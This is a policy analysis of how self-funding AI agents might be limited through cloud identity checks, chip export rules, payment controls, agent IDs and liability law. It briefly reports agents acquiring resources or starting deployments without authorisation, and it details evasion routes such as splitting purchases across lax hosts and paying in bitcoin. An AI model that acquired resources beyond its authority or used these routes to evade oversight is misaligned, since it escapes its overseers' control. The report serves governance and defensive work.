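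Axios also mentions an OpenClaw agent that decided to look for a job without a prompt from its builder, Dan Botero. That is a much milder case, since looking for a job falls far short of paying for a server. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) summarises METR's finding in May that agents inside four leading AI companies could start small unauthorised deployments but would struggle to hide them.

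### The likeliest starting point

Such agents are by far most likely to come from people who build them deliberately. Wen and PawLogic have already launched thousands of agents that are meant to pay their own running costs, while the evidence that agents seek resources without being asked consists of one well-described training incident and a few less certain cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because builders advertise their agents and an agent acting without permission may go unnoticed. But builders also have a large practical advantage, because they can give an agent an identity, a funded wallet and a working server, and can try again with a new agent when the last one fails.

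Poor profits are unlikely to deter everyone who might start such an agent, because some have other motives. Wen wants to show that an AI can live without a sponsor, PawLogic wants data, and Nous Research wants to prove that an agent is acting for itself. People like these may pay for hundreds of failures before one agent succeeds. At first, an owner or a platform could probably still stop that agent, unless its builder had deliberately given up the keys.

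## Identity checks on cloud customers

Most self-funding agents would run on rented servers, so governments could try to limit them by requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities, as banks already must. The United States has been working on such rules since 2021. The rules mostly target foreign hackers, Chinese companies and the developers of very large models, so an agent that rents one server would fall outside nearly all of them.

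### How banks check their customers

US law gives banks four main duties, which Egan and Heim (2023) explain in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. A bank must identify each customer, find out who really owns or controls any customer that is a company (its beneficial owners), watch accounts for suspicious use, and report such use to the government. Banks look more closely at customers who seem riskier. Each of the four duties has a rough equivalent for cloud companies.

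| Duty | At a bank | At a cloud company | If an agent uses the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Verify a name and address before opening an account | Do the same before renting out a server | The agent needs the identity of a person or company |
| Find the real owner | Look behind a company to the people who control it | Do the same | Somebody has to admit to running the agent |
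| Watch for suspicious use | Compare payments with the customer's usual business | Compare computing use with the stated purpose | Round-the-clock purchases might stand out |
| Report | Tell the Treasury's financial crime unit | Tell a government office | Investigators get a name, which may be false |

A cloud company has an advantage over a bank because it can switch off a server at any moment and the customer keeps nothing. But it usually knows less than a bank does about what the customer is doing. Many cloud companies promise not to look at customers' data, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes looking technically impossible.

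The record of the banking rules is mixed. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Some customers then began "structuring", or splitting up their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. A family of agents would split up its purchases in a similar way, even without intending to avoid checks. If 100 copies each rent a small server from a different company, no single purchase looks important.

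### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim wanted these duties so that the US government could see who was developing frontier models, the most capable and potentially dangerous ones. When they wrote, no US law required a cloud company to verify who was renting its AI chips, so a Chinese company that could not legally buy the chips could rent them.

The scheme would apply to customers whose total computing passes a threshold, measured in operations (single steps of arithmetic). Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out this total without looking at customers' data. The company would get a warning when a customer reached 50 and then 80 per cent of the threshold. At the threshold, it would have to complete the identity checks or cut the customer off.

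The checks are thorough. The customer supplies proof of incorporation, a list of directors, a general description of what the computing is for, and the beneficial owners' names, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers. The cloud company compares the identity details with government registers and reports high-risk customers, such as those on sanctions lists. An unclear source of funding also counts as a warning sign. This would apply to an agent paying from an anonymous wallet, but someone would have to check the source of the money to notice.

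The identity checks that Egan and Heim propose would not cover an agent that rents only enough computing power to run itself. They suggest starting the threshold at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. They expect nearly all customers to fall far below or far above that threshold, which keeps the scheme cheap. Their proposal also leaves out inference, the computing used to run a trained model.

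A footnote in the paper describes a hypothetical model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself. The paper argues that whoever gets access to computing power should be a legitimate legal entity, but its threshold for checks would let that model through. A later recommendation to run light checks on every cloud customer, and full investigations of only the largest, suits this case much better.

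### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls, proposed something close to that lighter tier. Its proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), was mainly meant to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers, attacking from them, and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up.

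The rule would apply to any US company that sells "infrastructure as a service", meaning basic computing on which customers can run software they choose. That includes small virtual servers, whole machines and free trials, but not domain names. US resellers would have the same duties. Foreign resellers would need a similar identity-check programme, and a US company would have to end its relationship with a foreign reseller within 30 days of learning that it had none.

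Cloud companies would have to collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, IP addresses and means of payment. But they would have to verify the identities of only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over a customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it. Each company could design its own method of verification, with or without documents, as long as it led to a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The company would have to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

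Each year, cloud companies would certify that their identity-check programme was up to date and state how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer. They would also report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The Secretary of Commerce could order them to restrict or refuse accounts from a particular foreign person or country.

This would hinder some agents. A host that now asks for only an email address and a password would have to ask for much more, and the free tiers that could help an agent with no money get started would no longer be anonymous. But it would leave a large gap, because an agent could enter an American name and address, and the company would not have to verify either unless something suggested that the customer was foreign. The Bureau of Industry and Security seems to have recognized this problem, since it asked the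 public whether the data would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

The rule would probably also not cover companies that sell only model calls, because their customers cannot install their own software. An agent that buys inference this way could face an identity check when it rents a $5 server but not when it pays for the model it runs on.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

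Commerce appears never to have finalized the 2024 proposal, which rested on two executive orders. President Trump issued the first, on identity checks for foreign customers, in January 2021. President Biden's order of October 2023 added the duties on foreign resellers and AI training. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for those duties.

The main rule now in force controls chip exports rather than cloud accounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which applies while the public is still commenting on it. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres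 and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including the customers' indirect owners.

Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Comments on the rule are open until 19 January, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the details could still change.

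Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would broaden Commerce's power by letting it control remote use of restricted chips as well as their export. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and a Senate version has been with the Banking Committee since December 2025. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, described the bill at the end of July as still moving through Congress. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

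The bill would do little about agents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as access "by a foreign person", which does not clearly cover an agent with an American owner or no owner. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text also defines cloud services too narrowly.

Neither the EU nor the UK appears to have a general duty to verify every cloud customer. The EU's AI Act, still in negotiation when Egan and Heim wrote, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the resulting duties fall on the model's developer, not on the company that rents out the chips. Egan and Heim described the UK in 2023 as interested in measuring computing power but wary of new burdens on AI companies.

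China comes closest to requiring identity checks on cloud customers. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to obtain real identity information from customers who register a domain name, connect to a network or publish online. Identity checks on small customers are therefore possible on a very large scale. But China built its system partly to control what people say, so other countries have good reason to hesitate before copying it.

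### One server against a frontier threshold

The 2023 executive order used a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations for the training of a single model. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers often use for training. An agent that rented a server with eight of them and ran it at full speed for a year would perform:

8 × 10^15 operations per second × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 operations

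That is 400 times below the threshold. The next table does the same for the other thresholds.

| Threshold | Size | Eight-chip servers needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | 40, for a year |
| Training GPT-4, Egan and Heim's starting point | About 2 × 10^25 operations, on the usual estimate | 80, for a year |
| 2023 executive order | 10^26 operations | 400, for a year |
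| November 2026 chip rule | 12 million units of processing performance | 95, at any one time |

The last row uses a different unit, total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 this is about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit reported by Morrison Foerster equals about 760 chips. At $1 per chip per hour, they would cost $6.7 million a year. The limit counts only computing for companies from the listed countries.

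The 20 servers that Hjalmar Wijk described in the 2024 forum debate could run about 300 copies of an agent, but even at full speed they would perform only a twentieth of 10^26 operations in a year. Real servers rarely run at full speed, so the actual total would usually be lower.

An agent that buys model calls is even further below the threshold. Suppose it uses a model with one trillion parameters, a quarter of which are active for each token, and produces 50 tokens a second for a year. At two operations per active parameter, generating that output takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a 100,000th of the threshold. Reading text would add operations, but not enough to reach the threshold.

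A lower threshold would not solve the problem. To catch someone who rents one eight-chip server for a month, the government would have to set it at about 2 × 10^22 operations, 5,000 times lower than the threshold in the 2023 order. Many universities and start-ups would then need a full investigation. An agent that downloads an open-weight model does no training, so a rule based on training operations would not cover it at any threshold.

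### What would catch a small customer

The simplest answer is to verify the identity of every customer, American or foreign, however little they spend. This would be an obstacle to an agent that has escaped or lost its owner and needs a new server, but not to one whose owner is willing to pass the check for it. In that case, the check would still help a victim or an investigator find out later whose agent it was.

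Checks at sign-up also do nothing about an agent whose owner has abandoned it, because the owner has already passed them. A host could ask the named person to confirm every 90 days that they still run the account. An abandoned agent would lose its server within about three months, however much money it had, unless it could give the confirmation itself, so the host would have to ask for more than a password. But many harmless websites also run unattended for years, and some of their owners would miss the email and lose their servers.

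Another approach is to require a named person behind each agent as well as each account. The Bureau of Industry and Security's test for a beneficial owner would adapt fairly well, since it is based on who exercises substantial control. For most agents, this is whoever holds the keys and can shut the agent down. A builder who has deliberately given up the keys could not truthfully name anyone, and the host could refuse the account. However, a dishonest builder could pay somebody to lend a name. A host also can't easily tell that an agent is using an account if the customer doesn't say so.

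The remaining option is to monitor how customers behave. A host can see how often a customer starts servers, whether many accounts share a source of payment, and whether anybody logs in through the website. But ordinary companies automate their purchases too, so these signs are only weak evidence that an account belongs to an agent without an owner. Suppose a host has 100,000 accounts, ten of which belong to such agents. An alarm that detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other accounts would produce about 1,000 false alarms, or 111 for each agent it detects.

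Whether these false alarms are tolerable depends on how the cloud company responds to them. Closing the accounts of 1,000 innocent customers would be terrible for business, but asking them to prove who they are would be a nuisance that takes most of them a few minutes. Banks already save their closest checks for riskier customers. A cloud company could do the same, using cheap monitoring to decide whom to verify.

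Monitoring by a single company would still miss copies spread over many hosts. Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies share information to catch customers who split a large project across providers, but note that US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. They suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the entries their customer lists have in common without revealing the rest. It would work well only on copies that reuse details such as a wallet or an email address.

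All these measures would work better if they covered the companies that run models for customers and those that rent out AI chips. Checks on both would reach nearly every agent that uses a large model, and hosts would not need to identify the millions of customers who rent only a cheap web server. Agents that use a small model on an ordinary computer would avoid the checks, but they would be less capable.

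### Can sales of computing power be closed to agents?

Richard Ngo, the main sceptic in the 2024 forum debate, argued that if agents stole money and then bought computing power legally, the thefts would be hard to stop but the purchases would be relatively easy to stop. Ryan Greenblatt doubted the purchases would be easy to stop, because the authorities would have to control everyone who buys or rents an ordinary eight-chip server.

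Wijk agreed with Greenblatt. He pointed to the large number of untracked chips worldwide, to sellers who ask almost nothing about their customers, and to people who could be hired to buy on an agent's behalf. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules, some other country might keep lax ones to attract business. Another participant mentioned renting three eight-chip servers the week before without an identity check.

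That anecdote shows that at least one company rented out large AI servers without checking identity in 2024, whereas the documented case of an agent renting a server for itself involved only a small one. It doesn't show that an agent could have rented the large servers, since the customer was a person and, if they paid by card, a bank had already checked who they were.

Ngo and Wijk disagreed partly because Ngo was asking whether agents could buy enough computing power to matter, while Wijk was asking whether anyone could stop them from buying any. Wijk accepted that the world could shut agents out of most of the supply, and expected their access to get worse as companies handled newer chips more carefully. On this evidence, identity checks could limit the number and size of self-funding agents but could not prevent them.

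Identity checks may be enough to shrink a family of copies even if they block only some of the new ones. In the earlier example, a family of 100 copies starts 20 new ones a week and hosts remove 15. If checks blocked more than a quarter of the new copies, fewer than 15 would start each week and the family would shrink. For this to work, agents must not be able to avoid the checks easily by renting from another provider.

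The main weakness of identity checks is that an agent refused by one host can try another. If 90 per cent of hosts refused customers they couldn't verify, an agent that tried 20 hosts at random would still have an 88 per cent chance of finding one that accepted it (1 − 0.9^20), and its copies could then go straight to that host. The strictness of the average host therefore matters much less than the capacity of the laxest ones. But agents concentrated on a few lax hosts are easier to find, and pressure on one of those hosts could remove many agents at once.

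Governments have some ways to apply that pressure. The 2024 proposal would have let Commerce cut off foreign resellers of American cloud services. The November 2026 rule goes further, because it makes a foreign data centre's supply of advanced chips depend on whom the centre serves. The rule is meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, but governments could use the same method to make data centres verify all customers who rent AI chips. Egan and Heim also saw threatening to withhold chips as a way to enforce a worldwide scheme, though they expected persuasion to work better.

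This method does not cover gaming chips that people already own, and it works only while foreign data centres want American chips. An agent with a small model could also run without the chips that the rule controls.

### What the checks would cost

Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial companies spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. These sums cover much more than identity checks, and cloud companies have fewer customers than banks. Even so, the figures suggest that requiring cloud companies to verify every customer would be expensive, and the agents this requirement is meant to stop have so far earned very little.

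Compliance would be hardest for small companies. The Commerce Department estimated that its proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The upper figure assumes that every telecommunications reseller in the country also resells cloud services, which is surely too high, but 99 per cent of those resellers have 500 or fewer employees. The department expected a manager to need about two weeks to design a programme and between half a week and two weeks for each update, plus two or three days of a lawyer's time. That is a lot of work for a host with five employees, though negligible for Amazon.

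To reduce the burden, the proposal let US resellers adopt their supplier's programme. Companies could also apply for an exemption if they followed good security practices. Some commenters on an earlier 2021 notice opposed exemptions, arguing that these would weaken the rule.

Checks also cost proportionally more for the cheapest servers. If verifying a customer cost $2, that would be 40 per cent of the first month's income from a $5 server, but 0.03 per cent for an eight-chip server at $1 per chip per hour, which brings in $5,760 a month. A host could easily add $2 to the larger bill, but might lose the customer if it added $2 to the $5 bill.

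Customers would lose some privacy. Under the 2024 proposal, a company would hold the name, address, telephone number and IP addresses of everyone who rented a server from it, and anyone who broke into its records would get them all. This matters most to people who have good reasons to publish anonymously, such as dissidents and whistleblowers. Banks already identify many of them through checks on payments, but don't know what they publish. A host that keeps identity documents could link their names to what they publish.

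American companies might also lose business. Several commenters warned that foreign customers would move to hosts outside the United States, and Egan and Heim had the same concern about customers who value privacy highly. If enough of them left, hosts abroad with lax checks would grow, and agents would have more places to run. Large companies may object less than small ones. Microsoft called for customer checks on AI computing in 2023, and it can absorb costs that would hurt a smaller rival.

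Most of these drawbacks come from checking people who rent ordinary servers, and those checks would do the least to limit self-funding agents. Checking only customers who pay for model calls or rent AI chips would affect far fewer small hosts and hardly any anonymous publishers. It would still burden small companies that rent out chips, and people who use AI models would lose some privacy. But identity checks on everyone who rents cheap web hosting are hard to justify unless self-funding agents become much more common or more harmful than they are now.

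## Controls on payments, platforms, identity and liability

An agent that gets past the cloud companies' checks still has to get paid and find a model to run on. Banks, websites and AI companies can make this harder, and courts can hold people liable for what the agent does. An owner who wants the agent to succeed can help it pass several of these controls, so they work best against agents without such an owner.

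### Payments

Banks and card processors have more power over an agent's income than over its spending. Roland Bewick's agent paid for its server in bitcoin, so closing a bank account would not have stopped it. But most customers pay by card, and an agent can't accept cards without an account in the name of a person or company. Every business in Andon Labs' trial had such an account. If they had taken only cryptocurrency, and only one customer in 50 had been willing to pay that way, their average revenue would have fallen from $17 a day to 34 cents.

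A processor can also delay payouts. If it held a new seller's money for 30 days, an agent that costs $10 a day to run would need $300 in savings to keep running until its first payout. Honest new businesses would need savings too, which is a good reason to keep the delay short. An agent can avoid the identity check if its owner lends it an account. The processor can still close that account after complaints, and the owner may then have trouble opening another.

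The companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze them. The issuer adds a wallet's address to a blocklist, and the program that runs the token blocks any transfer from that address, even though the agent still has its keys. However, the issuer first has to learn which wallet is the agent's, and the agent can limit its losses by keeping most of its savings in something else. If it holds $70 in a stablecoin for a week's server costs and the rest in bitcoin, a freeze costs it $70, though its savings are exposed to bitcoin's price swings. If the issuer blocks an innocent person's wallet, that person has to persuade the issuer to unblock it.

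Qu and colleagues point out that no one can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the level of the payment network. Most exchanges would ask for identity documents before converting an agent's bitcoin into dollars, but an agent that buys its servers and inference with bitcoin doesn't need to convert it.

New payment services could narrow this gap or widen it. Roberts (2026) reports in *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping* that users of Cloudflare's planned wallets will add money by bank transfer, so a bank will already have checked their identity. But Cloudflare also plans to let eligible users add stablecoins they already own. The strength of the identity check on those users will depend on how Cloudflare decides who is eligible.

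### Platforms

Marketplaces, email providers, social networks, search engines and advertising networks can keep an agent from reaching customers, but each controls only its own service. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, for example, the Qwen agent got around its email providers by sending Stripe invoices.

Qu and colleagues suggest "economic frictions" for automated users, meaning small costs that add up for anyone who acts in bulk. At ten cents for each email to a stranger, the 2,797 emails in that trial would have cost about $280, or 13 per cent of the money the seven agents started with. A person who wrote to ten strangers a month would pay $1. The charge would be much harder on a charity that writes to thousands of possible donors, and it would fail if some email providers didn't apply it.

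Platforms can also use CAPTCHAs or ask for a person's approval at sensitive steps. Bot checks still stopped the agents Saul and Tenner in 2026. But these checks also take up people's time and turn away agents that work for honest customers, which is becoming a more serious drawback. Cloudflare's chief strategy officer told Roberts that bots now make up about 57 per cent of web traffic, and her company wants websites to sell to bots. A website that wants this business can't block every agent, so it needs a way to decide which ones to let in.

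### Agent IDs

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone about to deal with an instance could use its ID to look up information about it. Chan and colleagues think IDs make most sense where an AI system handles money or contacts real people, and a self-funding agent usually does both.

An agent's ID does not have to include who is responsible for the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper by Chan and others, adds "identity binding", which links an agent to an existing legal identity because the agent has none of its own. For example, an agent making a phone call could identify the person who controls it. The link could be kept partly private, so that a shop would learn only that a real person was responsible, but a court could find out who.

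A pair of cryptographic keys can link an agent to its owner. The owner registers a public key under their own name and gives the agent the matching private key. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public one. A valid signature shows that the agent has the owner's key, but not that the owner approved the purchase or is even still alive. A registry would therefore need to cancel keys that owners stop renewing.

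Cloudflare announced a service of this kind, cloudflare.pay, on 4 August 2026. It gives an agent's public key a readable name that shows which account the agent works for. According to Search Engine Journal, users could reserve a name that day but not yet make payments, and Cloudflare's documentation of 19 August still describes the payment features in the future tense. The name leads back to a Cloudflare account, so its reliability depends on how well the account holder's identity was checked.

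Cloudflare makes identification optional, and the service does not stop agents that never sign up. Users who do sign up can stay pseudonymous. Cloudflare compares an unidentified agent to a visitor using a VPN, which hides where a connection comes from. Websites need not distrust such an agent, but they can ask it for more proof.

An optional ID scheme can still make the agents outside it easier to find. If 1,000 agents visit a shop and ten have no owner, the shop has to examine all 1,000 to find them. If 900 of the agents with owners carry IDs, the shop has to examine only the other 100. This works only if honest owners see a benefit in signing up, such as free trials that a shop would not offer to an agent without an ID.

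*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that voluntary registration will not be enough, because agents can lie about who they are and some businesses would rather not know. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its credentials first. The paper proposes that the law require agents that act in public to register, and businesses to verify their registration. A business that failed to check could share the liability for any harm.

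They also expect an unregistered agent to have trouble buying computing power, because the seller would have no legal protection if the deal went wrong. This would not worry a host that takes cryptocurrency in advance.

The larger gap is that people would face no new checks under this proposal, so an unregistered agent could claim to be a person and the business would have to detect the lie. Requiring every customer to prove they are human would close the gap, but it would burden everyone who shops online in order to control agents. Arbel and colleagues also describe a lighter version that would apply only in high-risk fields such as finance, where customers already expect checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged in a November update that it was too early to say whether agent IDs would work at scale.

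### What AI companies can do

An AI company can cut an agent off from its closed models by closing one account. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) notes that the company's usage policy prohibits fraud, so sending false invoices would be a clear reason to close an account. The company has much less reason to investigate an agent that sells translations honestly.

The agent could open another account, switch to another company, or buy model calls through a reseller such as PayPerQ. If it used a reseller, the AI company might see only the reseller's traffic, with the agent's requests mixed in with those of many other customers. Blocking the reseller would stop the agent but also cut off those customers.

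AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they look for in a model and the safeguards each ability requires. Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) used to be prominent in these frameworks. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, made it a threshold for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company changed it to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster work on stronger safeguards, but would not automatically require them. By May 2025 the checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, and the policy mentioned autonomous replication only as a related ability that might deserve similar attention.

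Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has no threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The four remaining thresholds cover two levels of help with chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. According to the changelog's explanation of the 2024 change, Anthropic had chosen ARA to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and later concluded that ARA at that level did not require the stronger safeguards.

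OpenAI made a similar change. Its first framework, from 2023, tracked model autonomy as one of the main risks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, moved ARA to a list of "research categories", which could cause severe harm but did not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a company will fail if it defends only against dangers it can describe in detail, especially in the case of autonomous replication.

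OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework has three tiers for loss of control, and it lists a related ability, acquiring resources "against active countermeasures", as an example in the highest. That tier describes models that outperform the best human experts on most complex projects, so an agent that pays for its servers by selling posters would fall far below it. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

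The framework also sets a high threshold for harm, giving as examples more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If 1,000 agents each cheated 100 people out of $20, the total loss would be $2 million.

These changes fit Richard Ngo's argument that ARA is a low bar and a poor sign of catastrophic danger. They are easier to defend as a decision about safeguards than about testing, because a policy that doesn't name the ability doesn't commit the company to measuring it. The UK AI Security Institute's latest published scores on such tasks are more than a year old.

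None of this controls an open-weight model after its release. The developer has no account to close, so control passes to whoever supplies the hardware. The model's safeguards may not last. Arbel and colleagues cite a version of a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model from which other people had removed most of the guardrails. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 10 GB, which fits on many gaming computers. OpenAI could have prevented this only by keeping the model closed, which would also have denied it to researchers and small companies that rely on open models.

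### Who a victim can sue

No AI system is yet a legal person, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) confirms. A victim therefore has to sue a person or company that may be anonymous or may have disappeared.

Qu and colleagues consider giving self-sovereign agents a limited legal personality, rather like a company's. A victim could then sue the agent, and a court could fine it or order it to carry insurance. Their reasons are practical, since compensation has to come from someone who has money. But they worry that developers would use full legal personality to shift the blame onto their agents. They prefer to attach duties to the agent's assets, so that a court could freeze or seize its funds. The people who deploy the agent or profit from it would stay liable, which would matter most when they had left out safeguards the law required.

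The proposal to make people who profit liable would cover agents that send money back to a developer. Seizing assets is meant for agents with nobody behind them, but it conflicts with Qu and colleagues' own point about wallets. A court can order a bank or a stablecoin issuer to freeze money, but it can't order the bitcoin network to do so.

A bond, which Qu and colleagues also mention, would avoid this problem because the agent would hand over the money before doing any harm. A $1,000 bond would repay 50 people who had each lost $20. Somebody, perhaps the payment processor, would have to require the bond, and an honest owner would have to tie up more money than most agents in the published trials earned.

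Other legal scholars share the worry about blame. *Operational Agency* (2026) calls the risk of a "liability shield" the main objection to legal personality for AI. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is a legal person. Its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing. A self-funding agent does own something, but often very little, as with the Manifund applicant's agent, which had $22.61 after a month.

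*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) draws on the legal philosopher Visa Kurki to treat legal personality as a bundle of separate rights and duties that lawmakers can combine as they like. They could therefore let victims sue an agent but leave out limited liability, which would otherwise protect its owner from the same claim.

### Companies run by software

An agent might get many of the advantages of legal personality from an ordinary company. The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that existing US statutes allow this through a limited liability company (LLC), a common form of small business. As *Law at the Speed of AI* summarises the argument, the company's operating agreement can give legal effect to an algorithm's actions. For example, the agreement might commit the company to renting whichever server the software chooses. In earlier work, Bayern described an LLC whose founder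 sets it up and then withdraws, leaving it with no members.

It's uncertain whether courts would let a company continue for long with no members. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which members govern partly through software, but the legal person is the organisation, not the software. A company with no members would also have trouble opening a bank account, because the bank would ask who controlled it. It could more easily sign contracts with businesses that don't ask. Arbel and colleagues note that many US states don't require an LLC to disclose its owners.

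Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that AI runs but an identifiable person has to own. Each action would carry a digital certificate, so a victim could trace it to the company and then to the owner. The owner would normally lose no more than their stake in the company, but courts could hold them liable for more if they had put in too little money or used the company to hide a fraud. Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly because it would encourage owners to register. They also argue that punishing someone who could not have prevented the harm does not deter anyone.

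They expect fines to influence the AI as well, because an agent that loses money can buy less computing power. This should work on a self-funding agent, which stops when its money runs out. But the fine has to be large enough to make fraud unprofitable. If a false invoice brings in $247 and one in 100 leads to a fine, the fine must exceed $24,700. An agent with $1,000 can't lose more than that, so most of the fine would have no effect on it, and the owner would have to be liable for the rest.

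*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) discusses agents that nobody admits to owning. An untraceable agent could avoid tax and undercut competitors that pay it. Fagan proposes assigning such agents new owners. Software on a server that only one person uses would belong to that person, and software in a large company's cloud would belong to the first person to gain decrypted access and take control.

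Under this rule, people would want to claim profitable agents for their income. Few would bother to claim a harmful agent with $20 in its wallet, so Fagan proposes that governments or charities pay bounties for claiming such agents. The new owner would presumably become responsible for the agent's taxes and conduct, which would discourage people from claiming agents with large debts. The rule could also encourage people to break into agents that only looked abandoned, and honest owners would have to spend more on security or on proving ownership.

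### What each control would stop

| Control | Who acts | What it would stop best | What it would miss | What honest users would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on computing | Cloud and AI companies | An ownerless agent that needs a new AI server | An agent whose owner passes the check | Paperwork and lost privacy |
| Payment checks | Banks and card processors | An ownerless agent that sells to ordinary customers | An agent that earns and spends cryptocurrency | Slower payouts and some closed accounts |
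| Stablecoin freezes | Token issuers | An agent that investigators have traced to its wallet | Savings in bitcoin | Occasional mistaken freezes |
| Platform bans and fees | Marketplaces and email providers | Spam in bulk | An agent that spreads its work over many sites | CAPTCHAs and charges |
| Agent IDs | Registries, and businesses that check them | Very little while they are optional | An agent that poses as a person | Registration, and perhaps proof of being human |
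| Account closure | AI companies | An agent that depends on one closed model | An agent with an open-weight model | Mistaken closures |
| Liability | Courts and victims | Careless owners with money to lose | Anonymous builders and abandoned agents | Insurance or a bond |

Liability and payment checks look most useful against agents that have owners, because both can reach the person who gets the profit. For agents without owners, the most useful controls are payment checks and identity checks at companies that rent out AI chips or sell model calls. Agent IDs are the least useful of these controls today because they depend the most on other people's cooperation.

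An agent could avoid nearly all of these controls by running an open-weight model, paying a lax host in bitcoin and accepting only cryptocurrency, but it would then have far fewer honest customers. Excluding its one large gift card seller, the x402 registry took in enough to cover the costs of about 34 agents.

Strict payment checks affect scams and extortion less than legal work, because criminals already persuade or force victims to pay in cryptocurrency. An agent that sells translations would probably run out of money before one that threatens to publish stolen files. The checks could therefore leave fewer ownerless agents but make a larger share of them criminal.
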